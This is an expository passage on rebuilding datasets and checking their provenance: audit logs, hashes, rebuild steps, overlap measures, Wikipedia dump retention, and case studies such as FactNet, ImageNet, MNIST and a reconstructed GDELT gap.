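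Maddi and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and write that reconstructing the whole process would require dated links to the sources, definitions of all 71 columns, the processing scripts and the coding decisions. A list of rejected candidates with a reason for each would be a good start. Most of the candidates are organisations and policies, so the team could probably publish the list after removing the names of people who made suggestions.

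### Checking whether the records are right

An audit log records what the program did. In an *accuracy audit*, people check whether a sample of records is true to the source. FactNet has both, and its accuracy audit tests whether the linked Wikipedia passages support the facts.

Shen and colleagues divided the links into 12 groups, or *strata*, by the size of the Wikipedia edition and the kind of match. They drew 350 links from each, 4,200 in all, so that small editions and weak matches were well represented. Two annotators judged every link independently. Their disagreements went to adjudication, as did a random tenth of the links they agreed on. The annotators' agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Shen and colleagues treat 0.80 or more as high reliability.

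Equal samples from unequal strata would distort a simple average, so each judgement counts in proportion to the number of links it represents:

precision = Σ(weight × correct) / Σ(weight)

"Correct" is 1 for a good link and 0 for a bad one. Overall precision was 0.921, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.913 to 0.929. It was 0.934 in the largest editions, 0.912 in the middle group and 0.885 in the smallest.

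A precision of about 92% is good for a fully automatic method, but it implies roughly 240 million wrong links among the 3.01 billion. The true number could be higher, because the calculation leaves out the 9.8% of items that annotators declined to judge, for example when they couldn't read the script. If all of those were wrong, precision would be nearer 83%. On the other hand, weighting the results for the three sizes of edition by their shares of the links gives 93.0% instead of 92.1%. The individual judgements would probably explain this small discrepancy.

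The audit of links can't detect facts that the program missed, so annotators checked 500 unmatched facts from pages with usable text in a separate audit. They found 24% of these facts on the page (95% confidence interval 20% to 28%).

The 24% is a share of the unmatched facts, not of all facts. In the largest editions, the program matched 79 of every 100 facts and failed to match another 17 on pages with usable text. At a rate of 24%, about four of those 17 were on the page. In the smallest editions, it matched 36 of every 100 and failed to match 46, about 11 of which were on the page. So even if the 24% rate is the same in every edition, the program misses a much larger share of the available facts in small editions.

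A `NO_MATCH_FOUND` entry for one of these facts is accurate, because the program found no match. A perfect rebuild would miss the same fact, log the same code, repeat all 240 million or so wrong links and produce the same hashes. Correcting the errors requires changing the rules and making a new build. The old log then helps to show what the change affected.

### What to keep out of a public log

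If a program removed email addresses from a collection of web pages and logged each one, the log would list the addresses that the researcher wanted to hide. A better log would record the removal rule and the number of addresses removed from each page. Even recording an address's location is risky if the page is still online, because readers could use it to find the address. Similarly, a list of removed harmful material, such as images of abuse, could help people find it.

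Hashes are only a partial remedy, because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and look for matches in the log. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this, but then nobody without the secret can check the hashes. Hashing is safer for long texts and images, which are much harder to guess.

The makers need to know who made each decision so that they can recheck a reviewer's work if that person misunderstood a rule. In a public log, a label such as `reviewer-1` is usually enough, though it may not hide the reviewer's identity in a small team. The mountain table's datasheet states that one researcher made it, so readers would know who `reviewer-1` was. Exact times can also reveal when people work, so a public log could give only the day.

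*A Multi-Analyst LLM Pipeline for Auditable Rule Discovery* (2026) describes a system that finds rules in medical measurements. Its makers withhold the rules, prompts, detailed decision logs and code, but release a redacted example for one data collection, along with hashes and total counts. They write that this supports inspection but not an exact public rebuild. They wanted to avoid revealing the rules, but the same approach could protect personal data. Dataset makers could publish the totals for each stage and a hash of the full log, and show the log itself only to approved inspectors. They should still combine very small totals, because "1 record removed at the subject's request" may be enough to identify someone in a small dataset.

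## Rebuilding the dataset and comparing the result

Once the researcher has published the manifest, the program, the rules and the log, a stranger who has downloaded the dump can run the build and check whether it produces the same table. Comparing the hashes takes seconds, and a match confirms that it does. If the hashes differ, the stranger has to find out how much of the table differs and why.

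### The steps in order

1. *Check the inputs.* Compute the hash of every input file and compare it with the manifest before doing anything else. If the dump's hash is wrong, look for another copy, because otherwise any difference in the table could come from the dump.
2. *Restore the environment.* Download the container image by its digest and the code by its commit number.
3. *Run the build.* Use the exact command in the manifest, with the internet connection off. If the program won't run without a change, write the change down.
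4. *Compare the output hashes.* If they all match, the rebuild has succeeded and there is nothing more to compare.
5. *Compare the records.* List those that appear in only one of the two builds.
6. *Compare the fields.* For the records in both builds, list the values that differ.
7. *Compare the logs.* Look up only the records that differ, since the log may be much larger than the dataset.

After a mismatch at the fourth step, it's worth running the build again. If the stranger's two runs differ from each other, the program isn't deterministic, and the stranger should look for a cause such as unsorted rows before suspecting the inputs.

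Mismatched hashes are common when outsiders rebuild software, and often harmless. *No Snake Oil* (2026) tested two tools that rebuild Python packages from public source code. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's matched the published file byte for byte. But after some standardising, the Python source code inside matched in 83.9% and 93.8% of rebuilds, so most of the mismatches probably came from packaging. Debian's record is much better because its developers have spent years removing such differences.

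In a dataset as large as FactNet, which takes up 894 GB in Parquet format, the pattern of mismatched files is a useful clue to why a rebuild differs. For most record types, a record's identifier depends on its contents and determines which file it goes into. One missing record therefore changes one file, and one altered record usually changes two, the file it left and the file it moved to. If only a few files differ, the cause is probably a few missing or altered records. If every file differs, a different build identifier or a newer Parquet library is more likely. Comparing the JSON files can show which, because a Parquet update wouldn't affect them.

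The stranger may also find that the code doesn't match the paper. *ReproBridge* (2026), a system for making machine learning research easier to reproduce, follows the paper in such cases and flags the conflict. In one project, the paper gave a training setting as 0.0001 and the code had 0.001. A separate analysis with AI agents recorded 238 contradictions of this kind, though nobody has validated them by hand. Following the code is better for rebuilding a dataset, because the code made the files. The Stack Overflow replicators would have got closer to the released data with the collection script than with the paper. The stranger should still report the conflict, since one of the two is wrong.

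### Measuring how much differs

Two simple measures cover most cases:

record overlap = records in both builds / records in either build

field agreement = records in both builds with the same value / records in both builds

Record overlap is the Jaccard similarity that Idahl and colleagues used for web pages, applied to whole records instead of runs of five words. Here are both measures for the researcher's table and the one that the stranger would get by running the same program on live Wikipedia in June:

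| Mountain | March build | June build | In both? | Same height? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Orrel | 2,914 m | 2,914 m | Yes | Yes |
| Keld Peak | 2,804 m | 2,804 m | Yes | Yes |
| Mount Tavin | 3,120 m | 3,112 m | Yes | No |
| Sarn Fell | 1,871 m | Missing | No | Not applicable |

Record overlap is 3/4, or 75%, and field agreement for heights is 2/3, or 67%. The stranger needs both numbers because, if the June build had contained only Mount Orrel, field agreement would have been 100% but record overlap would have been 25%.

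The results depend on how the stranger matches the records. Suppose an editor had also renamed Keld Peak by June. Matching by page number would give the same results as before, but matching by name would make the old name look like a deletion and the new name look like an addition. Only two of the five names across the builds would then appear in both, so the overlap would fall to 40%.

For numeric values, the size of the differences matters too. The three shared heights differ by 0, 0 and 8 metres, an average of 2.7 metres. Correlation is a poor substitute for this measure because heights recorded in feet would correlate perfectly with the same heights in metres.

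The stranger might decide that heights within ten metres of each other count as equal, which would raise field agreement to 100%. That may be reasonable for a hiking map, but the stranger should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to pick one that makes the rebuild count as a success. *Wrong but Useful* (2026), a study of messages between AI agents, rebuilt one of its original programs from a written specification because the program was missing. The study fixed a tolerance of three labels before checking, and the new ranges were within one label of the old ones.

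Some builds include judgements that nobody can repeat exactly. *Silent Revision* (2026) covers changes that AI companies make to their safety policies without announcing them. Its scripts reproduce every statistic exactly from the released coding sheet, but coding the documents again would produce only a similar sheet. The expected agreement on whether a company had announced a change is about 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and between 0.60 and 0.71 on the harder rows. A rebuilder can aim for about that much agreement with the original sheet, since nobody could expect a closer match.

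The stranger can then use the logs to explain the two differences in the June table and stop looking for a bug. Mount Tavin's entry has a later revision number and an input of 3,112, so the page changed and the program handled it correctly. Sarn Fell has no entry, not even as a dropped record, so its page never reached the program.

### FactNet's test of a million pointers

Shen and colleagues tested part of this process on FactNet. They took a million links to Wikipedia and tried to recover the linked text from the dumps, using only each link's pointer and the released configuration. For each link, the program had to fetch the right revision of the page, regenerate its sentences, infobox fields or table cells, select the right item, standardise its characters and cut out the marked part.

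| Recovered text | Sentences | Infobox fields | Table cells | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the same | 99.72% | 99.58% | 99.12% | 99.63% |
| Different spaces or invisible characters | 0.24% | 0.33% | 0.73% | 0.31% |
| Not found | 0.04% | 0.09% | 0.15% | 0.06% |

Table cells failed the exact-match comparison about three times as often as sentences did. Shen and colleagues inspected a sample of the failures and attributed 41% to templates nested inside other templates, 36% to unusual table markup and 23% to the codes that web pages use for special characters.

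If the overall rate holds for all 3.01 billion pointers, about 11 million are inexact. About 9 million of these would still lead to the right passage, with a stray space or an invisible character out of place. The other 2 million or so would not lead to any passage. The estimate is rough, mainly because it isn't clear how Shen and colleagues drew the sample, which they call stratified in the main text and uniform across languages in an appendix. Weighting the three kinds of text by their shares of the whole dataset gives about 12 million inexact pointers instead.

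These are good results for anyone who wants to read the evidence behind a fact, but they raise some doubt about the claim that FactNet is fully deterministic. With the same dumps, software and rules, every pointer should lead back to exactly the same text. Perhaps the program that looks up pointers treats some rare markup differently from the one that created them. If the build itself varied this much, hardly any file hash would match, because 11 million changed records spread over 10,000 files would average about 1,100 per file. However, the standard release leaves out the text, so some of the variation might not affect its files.

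The makers ran this test themselves, on inputs they had already fixed. It covers only the last stage, retrieving the text from a pointer. A full rebuild by an outsider would also test whether the program finds the same matches and forms the same groups of facts, and whether the manifest lists everything the build needs. No outsider seems to have published such a rebuild. Shen and colleagues provide a tool for checking pointers against a local copy of the dumps, so an outsider could repeat the smaller test. They also mark fragile pointers so users can exclude them.

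### Two figures that a recount could settle

FactNet's published statistics contain a contradiction that would be easy to resolve. In the main text, the five languages with the most links to Wikipedia account for 63.4% of all links and the top ten for 76.1%, but in an appendix table the shares are 43.9% and 60.6%. The revised paper of May 2026 still has both sets of figures.

The table is internally consistent. Its counts for English, German, French, Spanish and Russian add up to 1.32 billion, which is 43.9% of 3.01 billion. No single total would explain both percentages in the main text, because 1.32 billion is 63.4% of 2.08 billion, while the top ten's 1.82 billion is 76.1% of 2.39 billion.

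But the table conflicts with another of Shen and colleagues' statistics. They calculate an "effective number" of languages, meaning how many equally large languages would give the same spread:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here *p* is each language's share of the links. The paper reports a value of about 18.7, but the ten shares in the table imply a value of at least about 20, however the other 306 languages divide the rest. The 18.7 therefore probably came from a more concentrated set of counts, perhaps those used in the main text.

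Each link's record includes its language, so anyone with the released files could count the links in each language in a single pass, without rebuilding the dataset. The makers may have changed the files since they wrote the paper, so anyone who recounts should state which version they used.

### A full rebuild and a check without one

In *TEMPLAR Wales*, Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu (2026) went further than the FactNet test, on a much smaller dataset of 3,757 settlements in Wales, with the Welsh words that appear in their names and measurements of the land around them. They ran a clean rebuild, and the hashes of all four tables matched those of the approved release.

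This rebuild also has limits. The makers did it themselves, starting from their own frozen project files. They can't pass on the original maps and elevation data, so an outsider has to get these from the providers. The place names come from a copy of an Ordnance Survey product dated 29 January 2026, so someone who downloads the current version may get different names.

Outsiders can repeat one part of the work in full, the search for Welsh elements in settlement names, because the names, the list of 24 elements and the search program are all public. Karakuş and Eyüpoğlu ran the program again and got the same 1,350 matches in 1,294 settlements. They also keep fixed counts for a few elements, such as 84 matches for *bryn* (hill), which anyone rebuilding the dataset can use as a quick first check.

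Identical hashes couldn't show whether the measurements were reliable, so they recalculated the terrain figures from a second, independently produced elevation model. The mean height of the land within two kilometres of a settlement differed between the models by 1.2 metres on average, and the settlement's height relative to that land differed by 2.7 metres. This is strong evidence that the terrain figures don't depend much on the choice of elevation model.

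Some datasets have no single build to repeat. In *Causals*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 1.27 million relationships between companies, goods, events and other things from news reports. The records accumulated over successive versions of the extraction program and the schema. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they lack some information about the models and how the articles were collected, which limits anyone's ability to reproduce the original construction. They also left the articles' text out of the release.

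They instead provide a script that checks the released files. It recomputes the hashes, compares the counts with the manifest, looks for duplicate identifiers and tests whether every relationship connects two existing records. Everything matched. The script also found faults that can't be detected by comparing hashes. For example, one field contained dates for 264,439 relationships, and a standard date parser couldn't read 36,812 of them.

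A script like this takes little effort, and any dataset could have one. Running it doesn't test whether the extraction program would produce the same relationships again, or whether the relationships are true. Lin and colleagues have no representative estimate of the relationships' accuracy.

*RXSynth* originally split its records into training and test sets in memory, without saving the split to a file. It later recreated the split from the saved random seeds and checked it against the saved predictions, so others can now use it.

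### Rebuilds by outsiders

Most outside tests check a paper's results, and rebuilding the dataset is only one step in them. But a few large projects give a good idea of how hard that step is.

Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, describe a project by the Institute for Replication and the journal *Psychological Science*. Sixty-seven independent teams tried to reproduce 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. They did much better when they could start from the authors' final dataset:

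| Starting point | Fully reproducible | Partly reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final dataset | 58.2% | 32.8% | 9.0% |
| Raw data | 28.4% | 34.3% | 37.3% |

Brodeur and colleagues report that preparing the data was often harder than running the final analysis. Teams had to clean the data, exclude the right people, construct the variables and assemble the final sample. A build program and its rules should record these steps. The gap doesn't measure only the difficulty of rebuilding, because authors also shared their materials unevenly. The teams' results also don't show how a dataset with a complete manifest would have fared.

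*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) sampled 600 papers from 2009 to 2018. Authors made data available for only 144. For another 38, the team obtained the source data and could reconstruct the dataset. The team assessed 143 of these 182 datasets and rated 53.6% of the corresponding papers as precisely reproducible. That rate combines the authors' datasets with the reconstructed ones, so it doesn't show whether reconstruction made precise reproduction less likely.

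AI agents could make such tests much cheaper. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model on 4,452 published packages of data and code from five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices for 3,460 of the packages (78%). That count doesn't show how many discrepancies were serious. The model also started from the packaged data, so the test couldn't show whether anyone could rebuild those data from the source.

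Agents have more trouble when they must fill in missing steps. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether four agents could reproduce the central claims of machine learning papers. The best success rate was 41% when the papers came with code, data and trained models, and 15% when the agent had to rebuild the method from the paper. This drop resembles the one in psychology, although *RECLAIM* tested methods rather than datasets and the two groups contained different papers. Agents are improving quickly, so both rates may soon be out of date.

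Some agents in *RECLAIM* rebuilt a method without checking it against the paper, and some measured the wrong released file. The two strongest agents made the first mistake less often than the two weakest, but were no better at avoiding the second. A dataset's manifest almost completely prevents the second mistake, because the agent can identify the right file by its hash. *RECLAIM* also used a separate auditor to examine what each agent had run, instead of accepting the agent's own report. Anyone who asks an agent to rebuild a dataset should do the same, and should compute the output hashes themselves.

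Agents can also test whether a description is precise enough. For *Wrong but Useful*, separate AI agents rewrote the major analyses without seeing the original code. The results agreed, but the paper describes this as agreement between implementations, not an independent replication. If the stranger and an agent each wrote a new program from the researcher's rules and got the same four heights, the rules would probably be clear.

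### Replicating ImageNet from a description

Two projects from 2019 show what happens without the original build. The first involved ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test programs that recognise objects. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test set by following the original description as closely as they could. They wanted to know whether years of testing on the same images had made the programs look better than they were.

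Recht and colleagues collected candidate photographs from Flickr, the main source for the original dataset, and limited them to a similar period. Paid workers then selected the photographs that showed a given object. The researchers recorded the share of workers who selected each photograph, and chose new photographs so that the distribution of these shares was similar to that of the original dataset. The finished set had 10,000 photographs, ten for each of 1,000 categories.

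Accuracy on the new set was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. Yet the programs ranked in nearly the same order, and gains in accuracy on the old images went with slightly larger gains on the new ones. This was evidence against the idea that researchers had simply tuned their programs to the old test set. Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were probably a little harder to classify.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also reports results on two other versions, made from photographs that more of the workers had selected. Average accuracy was about 3 points lower than on the original test set for one version and 2 points higher for the other. All three versions fit a loose description of ImageNet, so a small decision about which photographs to keep turned a large drop into a gain.

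Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a fault in the matching. Only a limited number of workers had judged each photograph, so the share who selected it was a noisy measure of how clear it was. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose ten workers judge each photograph, and each worker selects a clear one 90% of the time and an unclear one 50% of the time. Both pools contain some photographs that exactly seven workers selected:

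| Pool | Share of clear photographs | True selection rate of those with 7 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Old photographs | 80% | 76% |
| New candidates | 40% | 60% |

The scores are identical, but more of the new photographs are unclear ones that scored well by chance. Matching the scores therefore produces a harder test set. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues accounted for most of the 11.7-point drop, leaving about 3.6 ± 1.5 points unexplained.

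Recht and colleagues had followed the description carefully and published enough detail for others to find the fault. But they had no original build to run, so they couldn't test their selection step on the old candidates. Another team had to take new measurements to distinguish a real weakness in the programs from a side effect of the replication.

### Reconstructing MNIST

MNIST is a set of 70,000 small pictures of handwritten digits, prepared in the 1990s from larger collections published by NIST, the US standards agency. The collections and the finished pictures survived, but the exact steps between them were lost. Yadav and Bottou (2019) set out to recover those steps in *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits*. Bottou had co-written a 1994 paper that described the preparation but left important details unspecified.

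Unlike Recht and colleagues, Yadav and Bottou had the original source and a copy of the result. They wrote a first version of the program from the old description and ran it on the NIST collections. Then they paired each MNIST digit with the most similar one in their own output and adjusted the program to reduce the differences, repeating this until the two sets were nearly the same. Some pixels still differed, but replacing one set with the other made no significant difference to accuracy.

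Yadav and Bottou also recovered the lost link between each MNIST digit and its NIST source, including a number identifying the writer. The public test set had only 10,000 digits, and they reconstructed the other 50,000 that MNIST's makers had prepared but never distributed.

Nobody could have tuned a program to those 50,000 digits, so they were a good way to test the worry behind the ImageNet project. A standard program misread about 0.8% of the public test digits and about 1.1% of the recovered ones. Across many programs, error rates differed slightly between the two sets, but the programs that did better on the public digits generally did better on the recovered ones too. Yadav and Bottou concluded that 25 years of reusing the same test set had done less damage than people might have feared.

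## Rebuilding after the source has changed or disappeared

Yadav and Bottou could work out how MNIST's makers had prepared the digits because NIST's original collections still existed. A complete manifest already records the preparation steps, and it stays correct because the hash of a dump never changes. But after a year or two, the dump itself may no longer be available.

### How long a dump stays online

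Wikimedia deletes old dumps automatically. Its *Puppet Class*, a settings file for the dump servers, limits how many dumps of each wiki stay available. Each limit is one higher than the number of dumps Wikimedia keeps, to leave room for the next one. The last column of the table assumes that the limits stayed the same when dumps became monthly in January 2026.

| Wikis | Dumps kept | Time online with two a month | Time online with one a month |
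|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia and Wikidata | 6 | About 3 months | About 6 months |
| 14 other large wikis, such as the German Wikipedia | 7 | About 3½ months | About 7 months |
| All others | 9 | About 4½ months | About 9 months |

By these numbers, the English Wikipedia dump of 1 November 2025 that FactNet uses would have left Wikimedia's servers around the beginning of March 2026, within weeks of the FactNet paper's release. The dumps of the smallest editions would have lasted until about June. (The Wikidata file that FactNet uses is in a different format, which Wikimedia publishes separately.)

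Other files may disappear sooner. When the HTML dumps were new, Wikimedia hoped to keep three runs, or about six weeks' worth. Another Wikimedia *Puppet Class* deletes a separate dataset of page and editor history after 180 days. The new XML exports also have an automatic purge, but the Phabricator discussion doesn't give a time limit.

Mirrors, copies of the download site on other organisations' servers, don't necessarily keep files longer than the original site does. The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's community newspaper, reported that each mirror held at least the five latest monthly dumps and that one, Your.org, also held all the earlier ones. Debian's *Index of /mirror/wikimedia.org/dumps/enwiki*, a listing from 2024, has only five dumps of the English Wikipedia, the oldest about two months older than the newest.

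The Internet Archive, a non-profit library of websites and other digital material, is the best place to look for older dumps, but its collection depends heavily on volunteers. According to Archive Team, a group that saves endangered websites, a single user manages the automated transfer of dumps. In September 2025 a volunteer on Wikimedia Phabricator mentioned still having more than 40 GB to upload. Comparing an archived dump's hash with the one in the manifest shows whether it is the right file, which is especially important for a month like September 2025, when two different files had the same name.

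Dataset makers are safest depositing their own copy of the source in a research archive. The English articles file is 24 GB, which is within the usual limits of some free archives. FactNet's inputs would total well over 100 GB, but that is still much smaller than the finished dataset, which is 894 GB. The researcher with the mountain table could just save four pages.

### What edits, deletions and merges remove

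Most changes to a Wikipedia page leave its old revisions readable:

| What happens | Can ordinary readers still open the old revision? |
|---|---|
| An editor changes the text | Yes |
| An editor renames the page | Yes, with the same page and revision numbers |
| An editor turns the page into a redirect to another page | Yes |
| An administrator deletes the page | No |
| An administrator hides the revision | No, although its number stays in the page's history |
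| A specially trusted user suppresses the revision | No, and ordinary administrators can't either |

An edit therefore doesn't affect a pointer that includes a revision number, but it can easily break a pointer to the live page, even if the relevant sentence stays the same. For example, if someone adds a sentence at the top of the article on Keld Peak, the fourth sentence becomes the fifth, and a pointer to the fourth sentence now leads to the wrong one.

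Hidden revisions are easy to overlook. Suppose someone pastes a copyrighted paragraph into the article on Mount Orrel and nobody notices for a year. An administrator who removes it will often hide every revision that contained it, which also hides a year of unrelated infobox heights. Later full-history dumps still list those revisions, but without their text.

Merging Wikidata items is a common source of confusion. Suppose Keld Peak has two items, one from the English article and one from the German. An editor moves the German item's statements to the English item and turns the German item into a redirect. The moved statements need new identifiers, because a Wikidata statement's identifier begins with its item's number. Their claim hashes in FactNet also change, because they include that number too. Someone comparing builds from before and after the merge would find one height deleted and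 another added, although nothing about the mountain had changed. They can avoid this by replacing merged items' numbers with the current ones before comparing.

Shen and colleagues don't follow redirects when they standardise values for FactNet, because doing so might change the meaning of a statement. This makes sense within one snapshot, but anyone who compares snapshots has to match merged items themselves.

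### The edited page and the deleted page

In the invented example, an editor changed Mount Tavin's height on 10 March and an administrator deleted Sarn Fell in May. What a stranger can recover depends on where they look and when:

| Source | Mount Tavin | Sarn Fell |
|---|---|---|
| Live page in June | 3,112 m | No page |
| Revision from 1 March, by its number, in June | 3,120 m | No access |
| Full-history dump of 1 June | 3,120 m | No page |
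| Wikimedia's dump of 1 March, in June | 3,120 m | 1,871 m |
| The same dump, in October | No file | No file |
| Archived copy of that dump, at any time | 3,120 m | 1,871 m |

The full-history dump of 1 June contains every revision that the page histories still show, so it can replace the lost dump of 1 March for Mount Tavin. It does not include Sarn Fell, because a dump made after a page is deleted leaves out all of its revisions, even those from before the deletion. Only a copy made before the deletion still has Sarn Fell. If the administrator restored the page, its old revisions would become readable again.

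### How quickly addresses and identifiers stop working

Wikipedia and Wikidata change quickly. The English Wikipedia's revision numbers passed one billion in January 2021 and reached about 1.3 billion by the middle of 2025, which is more than five million edits a month, including edits to discussion pages. Wikidata has had more than two billion edits since it opened in 2012, many of them by bots. These totals don't show how quickly a particular dataset goes out of date, because some facts, such as a footballer's club, change much more often than others, such as a mountain's height.

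Datasets that consist only of web addresses lose records outright. In August 2026, Idahl and colleagues could re-download less than half of their German academic collection. For the web in general, *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center study, found that 38% of a sample of pages from 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8% of the pages from 2023.

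Social media posts become unavailable even faster at first. Twitter's rules stopped researchers from publishing large collections of posts in full, so they published the posts' identifiers, which other people used to download the text again. Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly five million posts from the spring of 2023 and found that 18% were no longer publicly visible by mid-June. In most cases, the whole account had become private or disappeared.

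The posts that survive may still be useful. Zubiaga (2018), in *A Longitudinal Assessment of the Persistence of Twitter Datasets*, downloaded 30 Twitter datasets again, with more than 147 million posts in total. The surviving text was still largely representative of the original, even in the older datasets. Details such as an author's number of followers were less reliable because they had changed since the original collection. Twitter, now X, ended free research access in 2023, so a complete list of identifiers is of little use to someone who can't afford to look them up.

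An address can also start leading to a different file. When a website's registration lapses, anyone can buy its name and put new files at the old addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two very large datasets. With a published hash of each original image, anyone rebuilding the dataset could detect the substitution.

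### Moving old questions to one snapshot

Researchers with several datasets built from different snapshots of Wikipedia can try to move them all to the same one. Petroni, Piktus and colleagues (2021) did this for *KILT*, a benchmark that combines 11 older datasets for tasks such as answering questions and checking facts. Each older dataset used its own version of Wikipedia, so anyone testing a program on all of them had to process the encyclopedia repeatedly. *KILT* uses a single snapshot of English Wikipedia from 1 August 2019, with 5.9 million articles.

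For each question, they first found the page that contained the evidence, following Wikipedia's redirects if its title had changed. They then searched the whole page for the passage most similar to the original evidence. They measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short runs of words two texts share. A score of 1 meant that the passage was unchanged.

They removed an answer from the development and test sets if any of its evidence scored below 0.5, which removed 18% of the data in those sets on average. They didn't filter the training sets, presumably because a program can still learn from imperfect examples, but faulty test questions make its score wrong.

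The 18% is a useful guide to the effect of moving a dataset to a new snapshot, but it depends on the threshold. A passage can also score well above 0.5 after an editor has changed the one number that matters. For example, "Mount Tavin is 3,120 metres high" and "Mount Tavin is 3,112 metres high" share most of their words. Anyone rebuilding a table of heights would have to compare the values as well as the wording.

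### Reconstructing 17 days of news

KILT matched old evidence against a new source, but *ReGKG-2025* (Klimin, 2026) had to create substitutes for records that had never existed. GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, collects news articles from around the world. Its Global Knowledge Graph has a record for each article, listing the people, organisations, places and themes in it and a tone score, which is below zero for negative language. GDELT normally publishes a file of new records every 15 minutes. In June 2025 its collection broke down, presumably because of a failure at Google Cloud, and 1,665 consecutive files are missing, from the evening of 14 June to the early hours of 2 July.

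Klimin reconstructed part of the gap in four steps:

1. *Set quotas.* Klimin counted the articles from each news source in GDELT's records for the weeks around the gap and selected 5,548 sources that appeared both before and after it, with at least 50 articles in all. Each source received a share of a target of 594,348 articles, about 30% of what GDELT would probably have recorded from them.
2. *Find archived pages.* A program searched two web archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. It went through each source's pages in random order and kept those with a publication date inside the gap.
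3. *Clean the text.* This left 285,136 pages. The program rejected 2,489 of them, mostly because they contained only menus or notices. Klimin checked another 1,545 suspicious pages by hand and rejected 919. A further 108 failed at the translation stage, which left 281,620 articles.
4. *Recreate the fields.* Another program by Klimin approximated GDELT's labels and tone scores and wrote them in GDELT's 27-column format. Four columns for images and videos stayed empty.

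To estimate how much was still missing, Klimin assumed that the news follows a weekly rhythm. For example, GDELT's files for noon on the three nearest Mondays had 1,291, 1,070 and 1,061 records, so a missing Monday file for noon should have had about 1,141. The 1,665 estimates add up to 2.07 million records, and the reconstruction has about 14% of that number. Every missing file now has at least one record, but most of GDELT's smaller sources are absent. Klimin had left out 6,911 of them at the start, and the archives had no usable articles for another 1,247.

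To test the method, Klimin applied it to the week of 2 to 8 June 2025, for which GDELT's own records survive. The quotas came from other weeks, and the search didn't use GDELT's list of articles. Klimin then looked for articles with the same source and web address in both collections:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reconstructed articles that GDELT also had | 5,918 of 14,437 (41%) |
| GDELT's articles that the method recovered | 5,918 of 845,948 (0.7%) |
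| Average difference in tone for the same article | 1.69 points |
| Average tone of all reconstructed articles | +0.14 |
| Average tone of all GDELT's articles | −0.63 |

The other 59% of the reconstructed articles aren't necessarily mistakes, because GDELT doesn't record every news article. For the articles in both collections, Klimin compared the labels using F1, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and lower when labels are missing or surplus. The F1 score was 0.67 for people, 0.65 for places, 0.64 for themes and 0.46 for organisations. The reconstructed labels are fair approximations, but a study of a particular organisation could easily go wrong.

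The difference in average tone is more worrying. For the same articles, the new scores were on average 0.11 points more positive than GDELT's, while the whole collections differed by 0.77. Giving each source the same weight in both collections still left a difference of 0.70. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from which articles the archives had saved from each source, and improving the scoring program would not remove that part.

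The reconstruction of the missing weeks has the same fault, but the simple averages don't show it. Its average tone is −0.64, almost the same as GDELT's −0.68 in the week before and −0.66 in the week after. When GDELT's records are weighted to match the reconstruction's mix of sources, however, their average falls to about −0.95. The simple averages are close only because two differences nearly cancel out, one in the choice of sources and the other in the articles and their scores.

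The test recovered under 2% of the week's volume, compared with 14% for the gap, so its results may not apply to the gap. Outsiders would also struggle to check the test, because the release leaves out the test week's records and Klimin hasn't published the analysis scripts. Klimin recommends the dataset for studying the content of the news, with care, but not for counting articles or events.

In other respects, ReGKG-2025 is unusually well documented. It has a manifest, file hashes and a journal of every manual decision, and each record points to the exact archived page it came from. As long as the two archives keep those pages, an outsider has a far better chance of repeating Klimin's work than Klimin had of repeating GDELT's.

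### Shipping text or shipping pointers

Klimin left the articles' text out of the release because a page in a web archive still belongs to its publisher. Makers of datasets from Wikipedia can release the text too, since its licence lets anyone copy it. Shen and colleagues publish FactNet as two packages for this reason. The *structural pack*, with the facts, identifiers and pointers, is under CC0, which gives up the makers' rights as far as the law allows, so users don't have to credit them. The *evidence-text pack*, with the passages themselves, is under CC BY-SA, like Wikipedia. People who share it must credit the source, and any adapted version they share must be under the same licence or a compatible one.

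With two packages, people who need only the structure, such as someone studying how facts are connected, don't have these duties. Each record in the text pack includes the snapshot, page title and revision number so that users can give credit correctly. This still depends a little on the source, because Wikipedia lets people credit its authors by linking to the article, whose history lists them, and if the article is deleted, the link no longer leads to any names. A saved list of authors would solve the problem.

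Pointers may not save much space in FactNet, although saving space is often given as a reason to use them. Each of FactNet's links to Wikipedia contains a 40-character identifier, the identifier of a Wikidata statement and a 64-character hash of the language rules, in addition to any location. The average passage in FactNet's fact-checking test has 210 characters, so before compression a pointer may take up nearly as much space as the text it replaces. Pointers save far more space when they replace a photograph or a whole article.

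Their main drawback is that users depend on the source. Someone with only the structural pack can probably look up a single passage's revision online, but this fails for deleted pages and is infeasible for three billion links. With the text pack, they can read the passages directly.

Publishing both packages is the best choice for most datasets from Wikipedia. If the makers can't share the text, as with news articles, they can publish pointers with a hash of each passage and deposit the text in an archive with restricted access. Anyone who later finds a copy of a passage elsewhere can check it against the hash.

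### Permanent archives and requests for erasure

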